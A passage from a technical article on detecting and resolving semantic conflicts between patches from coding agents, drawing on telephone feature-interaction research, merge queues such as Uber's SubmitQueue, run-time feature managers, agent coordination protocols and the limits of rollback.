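Code Llama did no better than the older generators and took much longer. Only 5 to 12% of its tests compiled, depending on the settings, though the share was several times higher on two simpler programs. Barbosa and colleagues took one answer for each prompt, whereas a coding agent can compile a test, read the error and try again. Code Llama is also far weaker than current models, so these results are a poor guide to what agents could do now.

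The model did find one conflict that the other generators had missed, in a method that returns a list of event types. Each patch had added different items to the list. The test checked that the list had 23 items, as it did in one patch, and failed on the other, which had 21. Barbosa and colleagues checked the result by hand and counted it as a real conflict. It is one by the base-version rule, because each patch gives the list a different length. But if both developers only wanted to add items, the right merge would be a longer list with all of them. The test would then be too strict, like the one that checks both variables, and the finding of no false alarms would depend on how one defines a conflict.

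### Would specifications written by agents solve the problem?

Agents could remove one of the obstacles that led Horwitz and colleagues to give up on specifications. Da Silva and colleagues note that public code repositories hardly ever contain specifications of individual changes, and telephone engineers had similar trouble with old exchange software. A coding agent already has a description of its task and has usually just read the relevant code, so it could, with little extra work, write down what its patch should do.

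The other obstacle is also smaller if an agent proposes the merged program, because the tool then only has to check it. No tool can do this automatically for every program, but an agent can search for a proof, and software can check the proof mechanically.

Specifications could also settle questions that comparing versions cannot. A checker could reject 6.3 if B's author had specified that `mean` is the average of the numbers from 1 to 10, or accept it if the author had specified that `mean` is a tenth of `sum`.

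But an agent may put the same mistaken assumption into both the code and the specification. In the earlier price example, agent B writes a bulk update without knowing that agent A is adding a cache. B might describe its patch in either of two ways:

| Possible specification | With B's patch alone | After merging with A's cache |
|---|---|---|
| After a bulk update, the database holds the new prices | True | True |
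| After a bulk update, looking up a price returns the new one | True | Can be false |

These two statements are equivalent in the code that B has read, because every lookup goes straight to the database. B has no particular reason to choose the second. If it chooses the first, a machine-checked proof could correctly show that the merged program meets the specification even though customers would still get the old price.

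*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) gives some evidence that models make this kind of mistake when they write tests. Its term "semantic conflict" means misleading cues given to a model, not a bad merge. These cues made every model's tests less accurate. Errors that followed the misleading cue were more common (18–42%) than arbitrary ones (9–23%). Some tests passed only because the model had chosen inputs for which the cue made no difference. The experiment did not involve merged patches, but a test that repeats the code's mistake would be just as useless for checking a merge.

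A specification also has to cover what should stay the same. Telephone researchers ran into this as the frame problem. In the payroll example, agent B might write only that payroll staff and auditors can download the salaries. The merged program satisfies this even though everyone else can download them too. Agent A, which removed a redundant check, might write that its patch changes nothing for any user. Taken literally, that forbids B from giving auditors access, so a checker would report a conflict that does not exist.

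The base-version rule could deal with both problems. Each agent would specify only the changes it intended, and the merged program would otherwise have to behave like the base. Agent A would list no changes in behaviour, and agent B would list access for auditors. The checker would then accept that auditors can download the file, but reject the merge because ordinary employees can download it too. The rule would not catch the stale price if B's specification mentioned only the database, because the base has no bulk update to compare with.

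It might help to have a second agent write the specification from the user's request, without seeing the patch. That agent would be more likely to describe what users should get when they look up a price, and less likely to copy an assumption from the code. But if the request is ambiguous, both agents could misread it the same way. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, points out that human intent is not code, and lists resolving semantic conflicts among the field's open problems. Someone who knows what the change is for would still need to read the specification, though it may be much shorter than the patch.

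## How can many changes be checked without testing every combination?

SafeMerge took about half a second to check a merge. A batch of 100 patches contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a tool of that speed could check them all in about 41 minutes. Building and testing every pair, at 30 minutes a run, would take one machine 103 days and would not cover groups of three.

| Changes | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
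|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last column uses the formula 2ⁿ − n − 1, which *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2013) gives for the number of possible interactions among n features. This number grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added change. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of changes, so twice as many changes make about four times as many pairs. Calder and colleagues mistakenly describe the information needed about pairs of features as growing exponentially. As changes are added, more machines or a quick first check can keep it feasible to check every pair for quite a while, but nothing can keep it feasible to check every combination.

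### The chance of at least one conflict

Suppose each pair of changes in the batch of 100 has a 0.1% chance of a conflict, independently of the others. The expected number of conflicts is 4,950 × 0.001, or about five. The chance of no conflicts is 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or about 0.7%, so nearly every batch would contain at least one.

The 0.7% figure assumes that conflicts occur independently, an assumption the average of five doesn't need. For example, one batch in 20 might contain a patch that conflicts with all 99 others, perhaps because it renames a function they all call, while the other 19 batches have no conflicts. The average would still be about five conflicts per batch (99 / 20), but 95% of batches would have none. Real projects probably fall between these extremes, since a few patches change code that many others use and most do not.

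The calculation also gives every pair of changes the same risk. Two patches to the same function are more likely to clash than a spelling correction and a new payment method, and anyone who can identify the riskier pairs with little effort can avoid most of the checking.

### Filtering in telephony

Telephone engineers used simple rules to discard the combinations that were unlikely to interact, which they called filtering, and kept the slow, detailed analysis for the rest. In P509, a European project that ran from 1995 to 1997 with Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia among its partners, engineers first updated the service descriptions, then filtered the combinations, analysed the remaining ones in detail, and solved the problems they found.

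P509 left the choice of filter open. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, designed one that needs only a line of description for each service:

| Service | Who has it | Connection requested | Connection made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call waiting | B | A to B | A to B |
| Call forwarding on busy | B | A to B | A to C |
| Originating call screening | A | A to B | A to an announcement |

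For each pair of services, a program swaps the roles of A, B and C in every possible way and looks for six patterns. In one, the same person has both services and both respond to the same requested connection. This catches Bob's call waiting and call forwarding. In another, one service diverts a call into a connection that the other replaces with an announcement. For example, forwarding turns "A to B" into "A to C", and if C is on A's list, screening replaces "A to C" with an announcement. The program therefore also flags the call that reached a barred number.

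Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on 12 services, which form 66 pairs and, counting the different roles, 1,026 call set-ups. It flagged 95 of these, or 9%, almost instantly. They found no interaction among the set-ups it discarded. All 95 involved behaviour that might surprise someone, though not everyone would object to it. For instance, a forwarded call that ends in voice mail may be what the subscriber wants.

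A second filter did about as well on eight features from the 2000 contest. In *Design and Evaluation of Feature Interaction Filtering with Use Case Maps* (2005), Leelaprute, Nakamura and colleagues drew each feature as a detour on a map of an ordinary call. They kept a scenario if the call passed through both features, or if one feature made the call bypass the other. In one example of a bypass, B has a freephone number and A forwards calls to B when busy. If C calls A, the forwarded call bypasses the feature that charges B, so C has to pay. The filter reduced 715 scenarios to 54, including all 25 in which another team had found real interactions.

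In their review, Calder and colleagues list seven filtering methods and mark two as tested on an industrial scale. One used tables of interactions to check services planned for several European countries, and the other used the same kind of call map that Leelaprute and colleagues used. The review gives no error rates for either.

### What a filter can lose

A false alarm leads to some extra analysis, but a real conflict that the filter discards gets no further attention until it affects a customer. There is little evidence that filters rarely discard real conflicts. Even if the 25 interactions were a random sample, a filter that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. The reference list may also have been incomplete, and any missed interactions that were not on it would not have been counted.

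A filter misses some interactions because it leaves out the information needed to detect them. Kolberg and Magill's descriptions cover who is connected to whom, but not billing, timing, calls among three people or shared equipment such as the bridge.

The obvious way to filter patches is to keep only pairs that edit the same file. Xia and colleagues chose candidates for their benchmark this way because it takes so little computation. It would discard the payroll example, whose two edits are in different files. A filter based on calls between parts of the code would keep that pair, because every request for the export page passes through both the central filter and the export function. But it would also keep many more pairs that are harmless.

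*Morse* is a tool for ruling out feature combinations. Experts state general facts about their subject, and the tool deduces from these facts why certain features cannot interact. Engineers can trace each deduction to check the reason for discarding a pair, instead of trusting a rule of thumb.

### How many parts does a failure need?

Checking pairs is enough only if few failures need three or more changes at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) collected evidence on the related question of how many conditions must hold before a program fails. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

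Kuhn and his colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier results for other software. Among recalls of medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to show how many conditions triggered the fault. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of those faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, reports the same or nearly the same maximum across thousands of failure reports.

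These numbers are encouraging, but they count inputs and settings, not patches. A mistake in a single patch may cause a failure only when four conditions are met, while a call to a function that another patch has renamed fails every time. Many of the failures needed only one condition, so they were not interactions. People also report only the failures they have triggered, which makes rare combinations look rarer than they are.

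Apel and colleagues counted features directly in four programs. In the Linux kernel, they looked for code that the compiler includes only when a particular set of features is switched on. Most of these sets had ten features or fewer, but one had 34. This code often exists to make features work together, so the counts measure how many features programmers had to consider at once, not how many it takes to cause a failure.

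The effects that users could notice were simpler. For the compiler GCC, Apel and colleagues used faults that appear only with certain combinations of settings, which Garvin and Cohen had studied in 2011. For Apache, they measured speed. Interactions among many features were rare in both programs, though some in each needed at least three. Apel and colleagues warn that these early results may not apply to other programs, but they think the results cast doubt on the common practice of checking only pairs of features.

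Three changes can fail together even when every pair of them passes. Suppose a page must load within 100 milliseconds and currently takes 40, and three patches each add 25. With one patch it takes 65 milliseconds, with any two it takes 90, and with all three it takes 115. Something similar may have happened at the ride-hailing company Uber. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes how hundreds of changes, each having passed its tests, went into the riders' app within minutes, shortly before a launch. Together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours narrowing the cause down to a short list of changes.

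### Covering every pair with a few tests

One test can cover many pairs at once. The table shows five tests for four telephone features that subscribers can switch on and off.

| Test | Call waiting | Forwarding on busy | Call screening | Voice mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

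Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both features off, both on, and each one on without the other. Testers call a set of tests with this property a pairwise test set. Trying every combination would take 16 tests, and the number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of features. For 100 on/off features, ten well-chosen tests cover all four possibilities for each of the 4,950 pairs.

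Settings with more values need more tests. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 settings of ten values each, which allows 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covers every pair of values with 180 tests. Covering every group of four values might take 20,000 tests, which is feasible only if software generates and runs them.

A pairwise set specifies which features are on, but not what happens during the call. Test 2 has both forwarding and screening on, but it exposes their interaction only if A calls B while B's line is busy and the forwarding number is on A's list. The stale price in the earlier example also depends on the order of lookups and updates. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events.

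### Testing a whole batch of patches

Telephone features had to work in any combination a subscriber might choose, but patches usually have to work in far fewer. If a project intends to accept all 100 patches, the most important combination to test is all of them together. That single build contains all 4,950 pairs and every larger group, so if it passes good tests, nobody needs to examine the pairs.

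When a batch of patches fails its tests, splitting it in half and testing each half works badly for finding conflicts between patches. Two conflicting patches have about an even chance of landing in different halves, and then both halves pass.

Adding the patches in a fixed order avoids this problem. Suppose that patches 23 and 71 conflict and everything else is compatible:

1. A build with patches 1 to 50 passes, and one with patches 1 to 75 fails. Further halving shows that the failure first appears with patch 71. This takes at most seven builds.
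2. The engineer keeps patch 71 and varies how many of the earlier patches go with it. The failure first appears when patch 23 is included, which again takes at most seven builds.

If the batch had five conflicts, repeating the search for each one would take about 75 builds, including a new build of the whole batch each time. That is far fewer than 4,950. The method assumes that tests give the same result every time and that no later patch hides an earlier failure.

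### Merge queues

A merge queue does this kind of checking continuously. Developers submit patches to the queue instead of merging them, and the queue tests each one together with the main version and the accepted patches ahead of it. A patch enters the main version only if that exact combination passes. If patch A landed this morning, the queue tests patch B with A included, so it can catch a conflict that testing B against yesterday's code would miss.

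The simplest queue handles one patch at a time, as the Rust programming language project has done. Such a queue becomes too slow for a large company. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of testing for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days.

Projects commonly speed up testing in two ways. Google's Chromium browser project tested patches in batches, but one bad patch made the whole batch fail, and engineers then had to find which patch was at fault. A system called Zuul tests many patches in parallel, each on the assumption that all the patches ahead of it in the queue will pass. When one fails, Zuul has to restart the tests of all the patches behind it.

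### How Uber's SubmitQueue works

Uber's queue, SubmitQueue, also tests patches before the ones ahead have been accepted or rejected, but it chooses which builds to run based on how likely each is to be needed. With three patches in the queue, there are seven possible builds, of which only three will be needed. The following table applies Uber's formulas to an invented example in which each patch has a 90% chance of passing on its own and each pair has a 5% chance of a conflict.

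| Build (main version plus) | Needed if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | Always | 100% |
| Patches 1 and 2 | 1 passes | 90% |
| Patch 2 | 1 fails | 10% |
| Patches 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 both land | 76.5% |
| Patches 1 and 3 | 1 lands, 2 does not | 13.5% |
| Patches 2 and 3 | 2 lands, 1 does not | 9% |
| Patch 3 | Neither lands | 1% |

With three machines, SubmitQueue would run the builds with probabilities of 100%, 90% and 76.5%. If patch 1 then failed, it would stop the two builds that include patch 1 and start the ones it now needed. It estimates the probabilities from past changes, using details such as who wrote a patch and how many tests the patch had passed before submission.

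SubmitQueue also has a filter based on Uber's build system, which divides the code into units and records which units depend on which. A patch affects the units it edits and all the units that depend on them, directly or indirectly. If two patches affect no unit in common, SubmitQueue normally treats them as independent and can merge them in parallel. But patch A might change unit X while patch B makes unit Z depend on X for the first time. These patches seem unrelated when analysed separately, so SubmitQueue has to combine their dependency records to detect the overlap. Only about 8% of changes to Uber's iPhone code altered the dependencies, so the quicker separate analysis was usually enough.

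This filter would keep a pair like the payroll patches if the website's code formed one unit. But it relies on recorded dependencies, so it could miss two programs that affect each other only through a shared database.

At Uber, the chance of a real conflict among changes that touched the same part of the code rose from 5% with two changes to 40% with 16. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues counted a conflict as real when a change passed alone and the changes before it passed together, but the whole group failed. They counted textual conflicts as failures too. If each of the 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the last one, the chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The lower observed rate is consistent with conflicts clustering around a few changes.

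The main version of the iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time in one week before SubmitQueue's launch, and it always passed after the launch. In a simulation with 500 changes an hour and 500 machines, changes took about 1.2 times as long to land as with perfect predictions. The typical change took 80 times as long with a queue that handled conflicting changes one by one.

Changes can pass every check and still have a semantic conflict like the payroll one, because SubmitQueue runs only the project's existing tests.

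### Queues and coding agents

The 2019 figures predate coding agents, so they don't measure how often agents' patches would conflict in such a queue. They do suggest that the queue would come under strain if agents submitted more patches or if a larger share of patches failed. Doubling the number of waiting patches creates about four times as many pairs that could conflict. If 90% of patches pass and conflicts are rare, the guess that the next ten will all land is right 35% of the time. If only 70% pass, it is right 3% of the time, and most of the builds based on it are wasted. Agents could reduce this waste by running the project's tests before they submit a patch. At Uber, the number of tests passed before submission was one of the best predictors that a change would land.

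Uber has since improved the queue, which it says more than 4,500 engineers now rely on every day. The original version kept changes in the order they arrived, so a small fix could wait behind a large, slow change. *CI at Scale* (2025) describes a new version that predicts how long each build will take, lets small changes land sooner, and skips builds whose results it will probably not need. These improvements cut the computing resources used for testing by about 53% and the 95th-percentile waiting time by 37%.

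## Can interactions be detected and settled at run time?

A merge queue works because one company holds all the code and can test combined changes before releasing them. Telephone operators lost this ability when rival firms began adding features that first ran together on the live network. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) assume that such firms "cannot or will not exchange information." Calder and colleagues point out in their review that an operator could not even keep a complete list of the features in use, because other firms would keep adding new ones.

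Researchers therefore looked for ways to handle interactions during the call. Run-time methods observe the real features instead of a model, so they can work without documents or source code. But software that finds a conflict during a call has to settle it immediately, usually with little information about what the features are for, whereas engineers who find one at the design stage can change a specification.

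### Tables prepared in advance

A feature manager is a component that monitors messages between the features and the telephone equipment and controls which features may act. Early designs relied on tables. One manager used its table to check whether one feature's current state allowed another to start. Another passed each event only to features that its table listed as compatible. When Bob's busy line triggers both call waiting and call forwarding, a table entry could block forwarding while call waiting is on.

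A table of this kind needs an entry for every pair of features. In an exchange with 300 features, adding another requires 300 new entries. A company could fill in the entries as it developed each of its own features, but it couldn't do so for a competitor's feature without knowing what that feature did. Calder and colleagues found that methods with advance information settled conflicts best, but the open market had made that information scarce.

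### Recording normal behaviour

An operator can also learn what a feature does by watching it. Tsang and Magill (1994), in *Detecting Feature Interactions in the Intelligent Network*, proposed comparing each feature's changes of state with a "signature", a record of its valid changes. If the feature departs from its signature, the software assumes another feature has interfered.

Tsang and Magill (1998), in *The network operator's perspective*, describe how this would work on a live network:

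1. The operator runs the feature in a test environment and records its correct behaviour.
2. On the live network, a manager compares the feature's behaviour with the recording.
3. The manager tries to predict some interactions and avoid them.
4. If it cannot avoid one, it returns the call to a known state.

The feature's owner never has to reveal how it works. The operator can even record an entire old, undocumented exchange as if it were one feature. In *Learning to detect and avoid run-time feature interactions in intelligent networks* (1998), Tsang and Magill compared three ways of recognising a departure from normal behaviour: following sequences of states, training a neural network, and applying rules.

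The method depends on how complete the recording is. A feature may depart from it because of an ordinary bug, or because the operator never tried a rare but legitimate case. Some harmful interactions involve no departure. In the earlier example of a forwarded call that reaches a barred number, screening and forwarding each behave as they would in the test environment, so a manager that compared each feature with its own signature would probably find nothing wrong.

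### Trying the alternatives and rolling back

Marples and Magill developed a method that needs neither tables nor recordings. As Reiff-Marganiec explains, it wraps each feature in a "cocoon", a layer of software that can copy the feature and later return it to an earlier state. When Carl calls Bob's busy line, the method works as follows:

1. The feature manager sends the "busy" event to every cocoon. Each cocoon copies its feature and then passes on the event.
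2. The manager collects the responses. Forwarding responds with a request to send the call elsewhere, and call waiting responds with a request to play a tone. Two responses to one event indicate a possible interaction.
3. The manager takes one response, such as the forwarding request, and feeds it to the copies to find out what they would do next. It repeats this until nothing more happens.
4. It rolls the features back to their state before the trial and explores the other response in the same way.
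5. The results form a tree in which each branch is a possible course for the call. Once a branch has been chosen, the manager commits it by sending the real messages to the telephones.

Nothing reaches Bob or Carl until the last step, so the manager can explore bad outcomes without harming anyone. The method also finds cases where one feature's response triggers another feature, but it misses those where one feature keeps an event from reaching another, because the second feature then sends no message for the manager to detect.

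Marples and Magill concentrated on detection, and their way of choosing a branch was crude. Calder and colleagues describe it as a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec also describes a version in which a network operator picked a branch the first time a conflict appeared, and a database supplied the same choice from then on. That first choice is hardly practical during a live call, because the caller would have to wait for a ringing tone while the operator studied the tree.

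### Rules for choosing a branch

Reiff-Marganiec automated the choice. He uses "solution" for any way the call could proceed, and "resolution" for a solution that breaks none of a set of general rules. The number of solutions grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature runs without interruption, there are 15 ways to run some or all of three features in sequence, and 325 for five. He also lets messages from different features alternate, which adds many more.

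The rules come from studying a model of the system before it runs, so researchers call the method a hybrid of off-line and on-line work. An engineer builds a model with some example features, looks for bad outcomes, writes rules against them, and repeats. The rules concern types of message, not particular features, so they can apply to a feature nobody has studied. For example, one rule is that a caller should never get a spoken announcement and a busy tone at the same time.

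Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, in *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, list some of the rules. One forbids sending a call to two different places, and another forbids sending a call away while also changing the state of the person called. From the branches that remain, the manager prefers those that satisfy the most features, then those with the highest priority, and finally picks one. For Bob, the choice looks like this:

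| Branch | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding only | Carl's call rings at the other number | Allowed |
| Call waiting only | Bob hears a tone and can answer Carl | Allowed |
| Both | Bob hears a tone for a call that has gone elsewhere | Forbidden |

The rules remove the branch that makes no sense, but each of the other two satisfies one feature. Only a priority can decide between them, and if Bob has not set one, the manager chooses arbitrarily. Reiff-Marganiec therefore distinguishes technical interactions, in which no state of the system can satisfy both features, from violations of a user's intentions, in which the call proceeds normally but does something a user did not expect. His method concentrates on technical interactions.

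A companion method handles features that trigger each other, using the one-line descriptions from Kolberg and Magill's filter. Suppose a subscriber has a feature that automatically returns calls, and the caller's number is on the subscriber's own list of barred numbers. The cocoons detect that returning the call triggers screening. The manager then compares the two features' descriptions and finds that one requests a connection that the other replaces with an announcement.

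Kolberg and colleagues tried the two methods on ten features and 49 scenarios. Reiff-Marganiec's rules found what they call the "best" solution in all 28 scenarios where features responded to the same event. The companion method covered the other 21, where the decision was sometimes subjective. The results are good for a small set of familiar features, but they do not show how the rules would perform on a competitor's new feature.

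Both methods build on cocoons, which do not work in every network. In an office exchange, one manager can see every message, but in the public network each exchange controls only its own end of a call and cannot roll back features at the other end. Suppose A forwards all calls to B, and B forwards all calls to A. A manager that controls both lines can discover the loop while it is still working with copies. If the lines are on separate exchanges, the first exchange has already committed to forwarding the call by the time the second sends it back.

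### Negotiating agents

Griffeth and Velthuijsen, in *A Negotation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment*, start from the observation that a feature is usually only one way to get what a person wants. In one of Zave's examples, a caller hides her number and the person she calls has number display. If the caller is willing to give her name but not her number, and the other person only wants to know who is calling, the network can display her name. A manager that only chose between the two features would never find this solution.

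In their design, a software agent (a simple program, not a language model) represents each person or company involved in a call. Each agent has a hierarchy of goals, with general goals such as "a call between these two people" at the top and the network's basic operations at the bottom. The agent's owner marks goals as acceptable or unacceptable, and can leave others unmarked. A mediator passes proposals between the agents.

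Suppose Olga calls Fred, who has forwarded his calls to Kate's phone. Kate has a feature that requires callers to enter a key.

1. Olga's agent proposes a call between Olga and Fred.
2. Fred's agent proposes a more specific version, a connection to Fred at Kate's phone.
3. Kate's agent cannot accept a connection without a key. It uses the hierarchy to infer that the purpose is a call between Olga and Fred, and looks for another way to achieve this. It proposes that Olga enter the key and then get the connection.
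4. Olga's agent accepts, because she has marked every kind of call as acceptable.

Even after the agents reach an agreement, the call will fail if Olga doesn't know Kate's key. Griffeth and Velthuijsen argue that whether Olga should need the key depends on why Kate has it. If Kate wants to stop unauthorised people from reaching her line, Olga should have to enter it. If Kate only wants to avoid unwanted callers, and Fred is visiting her, Olga should get through without it. The agents can use that distinction only if Kate has recorded her reason.

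The procedure finds an agreement that achieves the caller's goal whenever one exists. If none exists, someone has to relax a requirement, and Griffeth and Velthuijsen leave open how the agents could do that. They also leave each person to resolve conflicts between their own features, so Bob would still have to choose between call waiting and forwarding.

More recent work looks for compromises when requirements cannot all be met. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, criticise earlier methods as "winner-takes-all" and instead partly relax the requirements of each conflicting feature. This is often possible in the systems they study, such as drones, where one requirement might be relaxed to allow slightly slower flight and another to allow a slightly smaller safety margin. Fewer compromises are possible with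 a telephone call, because it either reaches the barred number or does not.

### Few methods reached customers

When they wrote their review, Calder and colleagues knew of only two apparent industrial implementations, both of which used negotiation. Touring Machine was an experimental platform at Bellcore, and they found no conclusive report on how well negotiation worked there. MediaPath was a commercial product from Mitel, in which features exchanged information by writing to a shared "blackboard". Most feature managers were academic prototypes. The closest to a real system was DESK, the laboratory exchange on which Marples and Magill tested their method.

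Calder and colleagues could only guess at the reasons. Companies may have been able to handle the interactions they met by hand during design, and changing the network to let features communicate was expensive. Run-time checks also slow every call, including the great majority that have no conflict. Kolberg and Magill (2002) blame researchers for overlooking business issues, since many methods required detailed knowledge about services, which firms would not share.

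Many run-time methods simply ended the call when they detected a conflict. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is a bad resolution. One call costs little, and the people on it will at most be annoyed. A clever algorithm may take a lot of computing time and still produce a result that confuses them.

Their argument works because an ordinary call has few lasting effects and the caller can dial again. It would not work for an emergency call. It also assumes that conflicts are rare, because subscribers whose calls were cut off every day would switch telephone companies. Rejecting an AI agent's patch similarly does little harm, provided that the patch has not yet had any effects. The agent can try again from the current code, using some additional computing time.

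### Coordinating coding agents while they work

Coding agents that belong to different people are in a position similar to features from rival firms, because nobody has authority over all of them. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, present a set of rules for such agents. Under the strictest settings, each agent has to announce its plans before it acts:

1. An agent tells a central coordinator what it wants to achieve and which files it expects to change.
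2. The coordinator compares this with the other agents' announcements and reports any overlap.
3. The agents state their positions. If they disagree, a person or a designated arbiter can decide. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed files.
4. When an agent submits a change, it includes a fingerprint calculated from the files it started with. If those files have changed since, the coordinator rejects the submission, and the agent has to redo the work on the new version.

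In one demonstration, an agent acting for Alice planned to fix a security bug in two login files. Bob's agent planned to remove duplicated code from the same two files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent edited anything, and both agents independently concluded that the security fix should go first. The coordinator then rejected Bob's first submission because it was based on the old versions of the files, and his agent redid the work on top of Alice's fix.

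This avoids a weakness of ParallACT's messages, which often arrived after an agent had written the clashing code. But the coordinator finds conflicts only by comparing the files or tasks agents declare. MPAC has a category for contradictory assumptions but no method for detecting them. The coordinator would have let both payroll edits proceed because they are in different files.

Qian and colleagues report that three agents reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. This was a single run. Without MPAC, the agents had to work one after another, with a simulated human passing information between them, so some of the time saved came from working in parallel. The comparison also did not measure whether the agents' work fitted together.

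Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, goes further and has agents write in the same document at the same time. Each agent typically receives the others' edits within about 50 milliseconds. One agent writes an outline of the program with a list of unfinished parts, and the others claim parts by writing their names next to them. After making a claim, an agent waits 50 milliseconds and starts work only if its name is still there.

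The document uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing data so that every copy ends up the same, whatever order the edits arrive in. This means no one ever has to resolve a textual conflict. If two agents insert text at the same point, for example, every copy keeps both insertions in the same order.

Pugachev ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web programs, with 300 runs in parallel and 300 in sequence. No merge failed, but some of the resulting programs contained semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same name or parts that expected different types of data. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had such conflicts, which would be only three to six runs. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These may be shares of the conflicts found, since they add up to 100% and cannot both be conflict rates if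 the overall rate is 5–10%.

Conflicts remain because a CRDT guarantees that all the agents have the same text, but not that the text is a working program. Two agents could add the price cache and the bulk update to one shared document, and every copy would contain the same bug. The system's checking agent relies on error messages from the programming language's tools, which would not report a stale price because the code is valid.

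Working in parallel did not reliably save time either. Depending on the program, it was between 21% faster and 39% slower than working in sequence, partly because parallel agents often wrote much more code.

Marples and Magill's telephone cocoons kept trial results away from other people until the manager had chosen a branch. In Pugachev's CodeCRDT, by contrast, agents build on each other's edits immediately, so the method requires that nobody roll back completed work.

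### Feature flags, staged release and monitoring

Software companies can also look for interactions after release. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. In a staged release, a company turns on a new feature for a small share of users, monitors errors and other measurements, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, the company can turn the flag off within moments, without building and installing an older version.

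With flags, different users may have different combinations of features, which was also a difficulty for telephone engineers when features were optional. A small first stage is also much more likely to reveal a fault in one feature than a fault that appears only when two features are both on. The table is for a hypothetical service with a million users and two new features, each turned on for a separately chosen random group of users.

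| Share of users with each feature | Share with both | Users with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 250,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the features clash for one in every 1,000 users who have both. In the 1% stage, there is only about a 10% chance that any user will encounter the problem. In the 10% stage, about ten users will. The company could give both features to the same 1% of users, so 10,000 people would test the combination from the start. It would then have to turn the features off one at a time to find out whether a fault came from one feature or from the combination.

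A monitor also has to check the invariant that the interaction breaks. One that regularly compares a sample of cached prices with the database could catch the stale price, but one that only counts crashes and error messages would miss it. Tsang and Magill's signatures had a similar weakness, since a feature could behave normally and still contribute to a bad result.

Which flag the company turns off can matter too. If it turns off the bulk update, no more prices will go stale, but the cache will keep returning the stale ones it already holds. If it turns off the cache, every lookup goes to the database and returns the right price at once. But the stale prices will reappear when the company turns the cache back on, unless someone has emptied it.

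### What rollback cannot undo

If a patch has no flag, a developer can try to reverse its edits, but this gets harder once other people have changed the same code. CFEngine's *Rollout and Rollback*, part of the documentation for a tool that manages servers, gives an example. One user adds the lines "seven" and "eight" to a file. Another user then puts a "#" in front of every line. When the first user tries to undo the addition, the software looks for "seven" and "eight", finds only "#seven" and "#eight", and fails.

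Even a successful reversal is a new change that can interact with other changes. If patch A added a function and patch C now calls it, removing A will break C. When undoing every change made since the unwanted text was added would be less efficient, CFEngine recommends writing a new revision that removes that text. The project should test that revision like any other patch.

Restoring the code does not undo all of its effects. Reiff-Marganiec's method assumes that features have no side effects beyond changing a few known values, such as whether a line is busy, and it cannot reverse a decision once the manager has committed it to the network. Programs that send messages, delete records or move money do not meet that assumption.

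- **Messages:** Once an email has reached another company's server, the sender's old code cannot remove it, and the recipient may already have read it. The same is true of information that someone has downloaded. Restoring the payroll website's permission check stops the next employee from getting the salaries, but the file stays on the computers of those who already have it.
- **Deleted data:** Suppose one patch deletes accounts with no recorded login, and another moves the login records to a new table. Together they could delete every account. Reversing both patches would bring back the old code but not the accounts. The company would need a backup, and if it made the last one at midnight and the deletion happened at three in the afternoon, it could lose 15 hours of other changes.
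- **Payments:** If the stale price causes a shop to charge a customer 100 instead of 80, fixing the cache does not return the 20. The shop has to make a second payment in the other direction. To do that, it needs a record of who paid too much, and in the meantime the customer may have missed another bill.

A refund is a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. MPAC relies on such steps when agents discover a conflict after changing shared files. Its designers plan to add rules for rollback in a later version. Some effects have no adequate compensation, as when a company reveals its employees' salaries, because an apology does not make people forget them.

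Trying out alternatives can be dangerous for the same reason. If a system cannot copy a feature, Reiff-Marganiec suggests resetting it and replaying the earlier messages to return it to the right state. This is harmless for a feature that only tracks whether a line is busy, but a payment program might charge the customer twice unless it was designed to recognise repeated instructions.

The telephone method avoided these problems by separating the trial from the commitment. Other software can sometimes do the same by holding an email for a few minutes, marking a record as deleted before erasing it, or reserving money on a card before collecting it. These delays help only if someone detects the conflict before they end, and a stale price may go unnoticed for weeks.

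## Can a system be designed so that additions rarely conflict?

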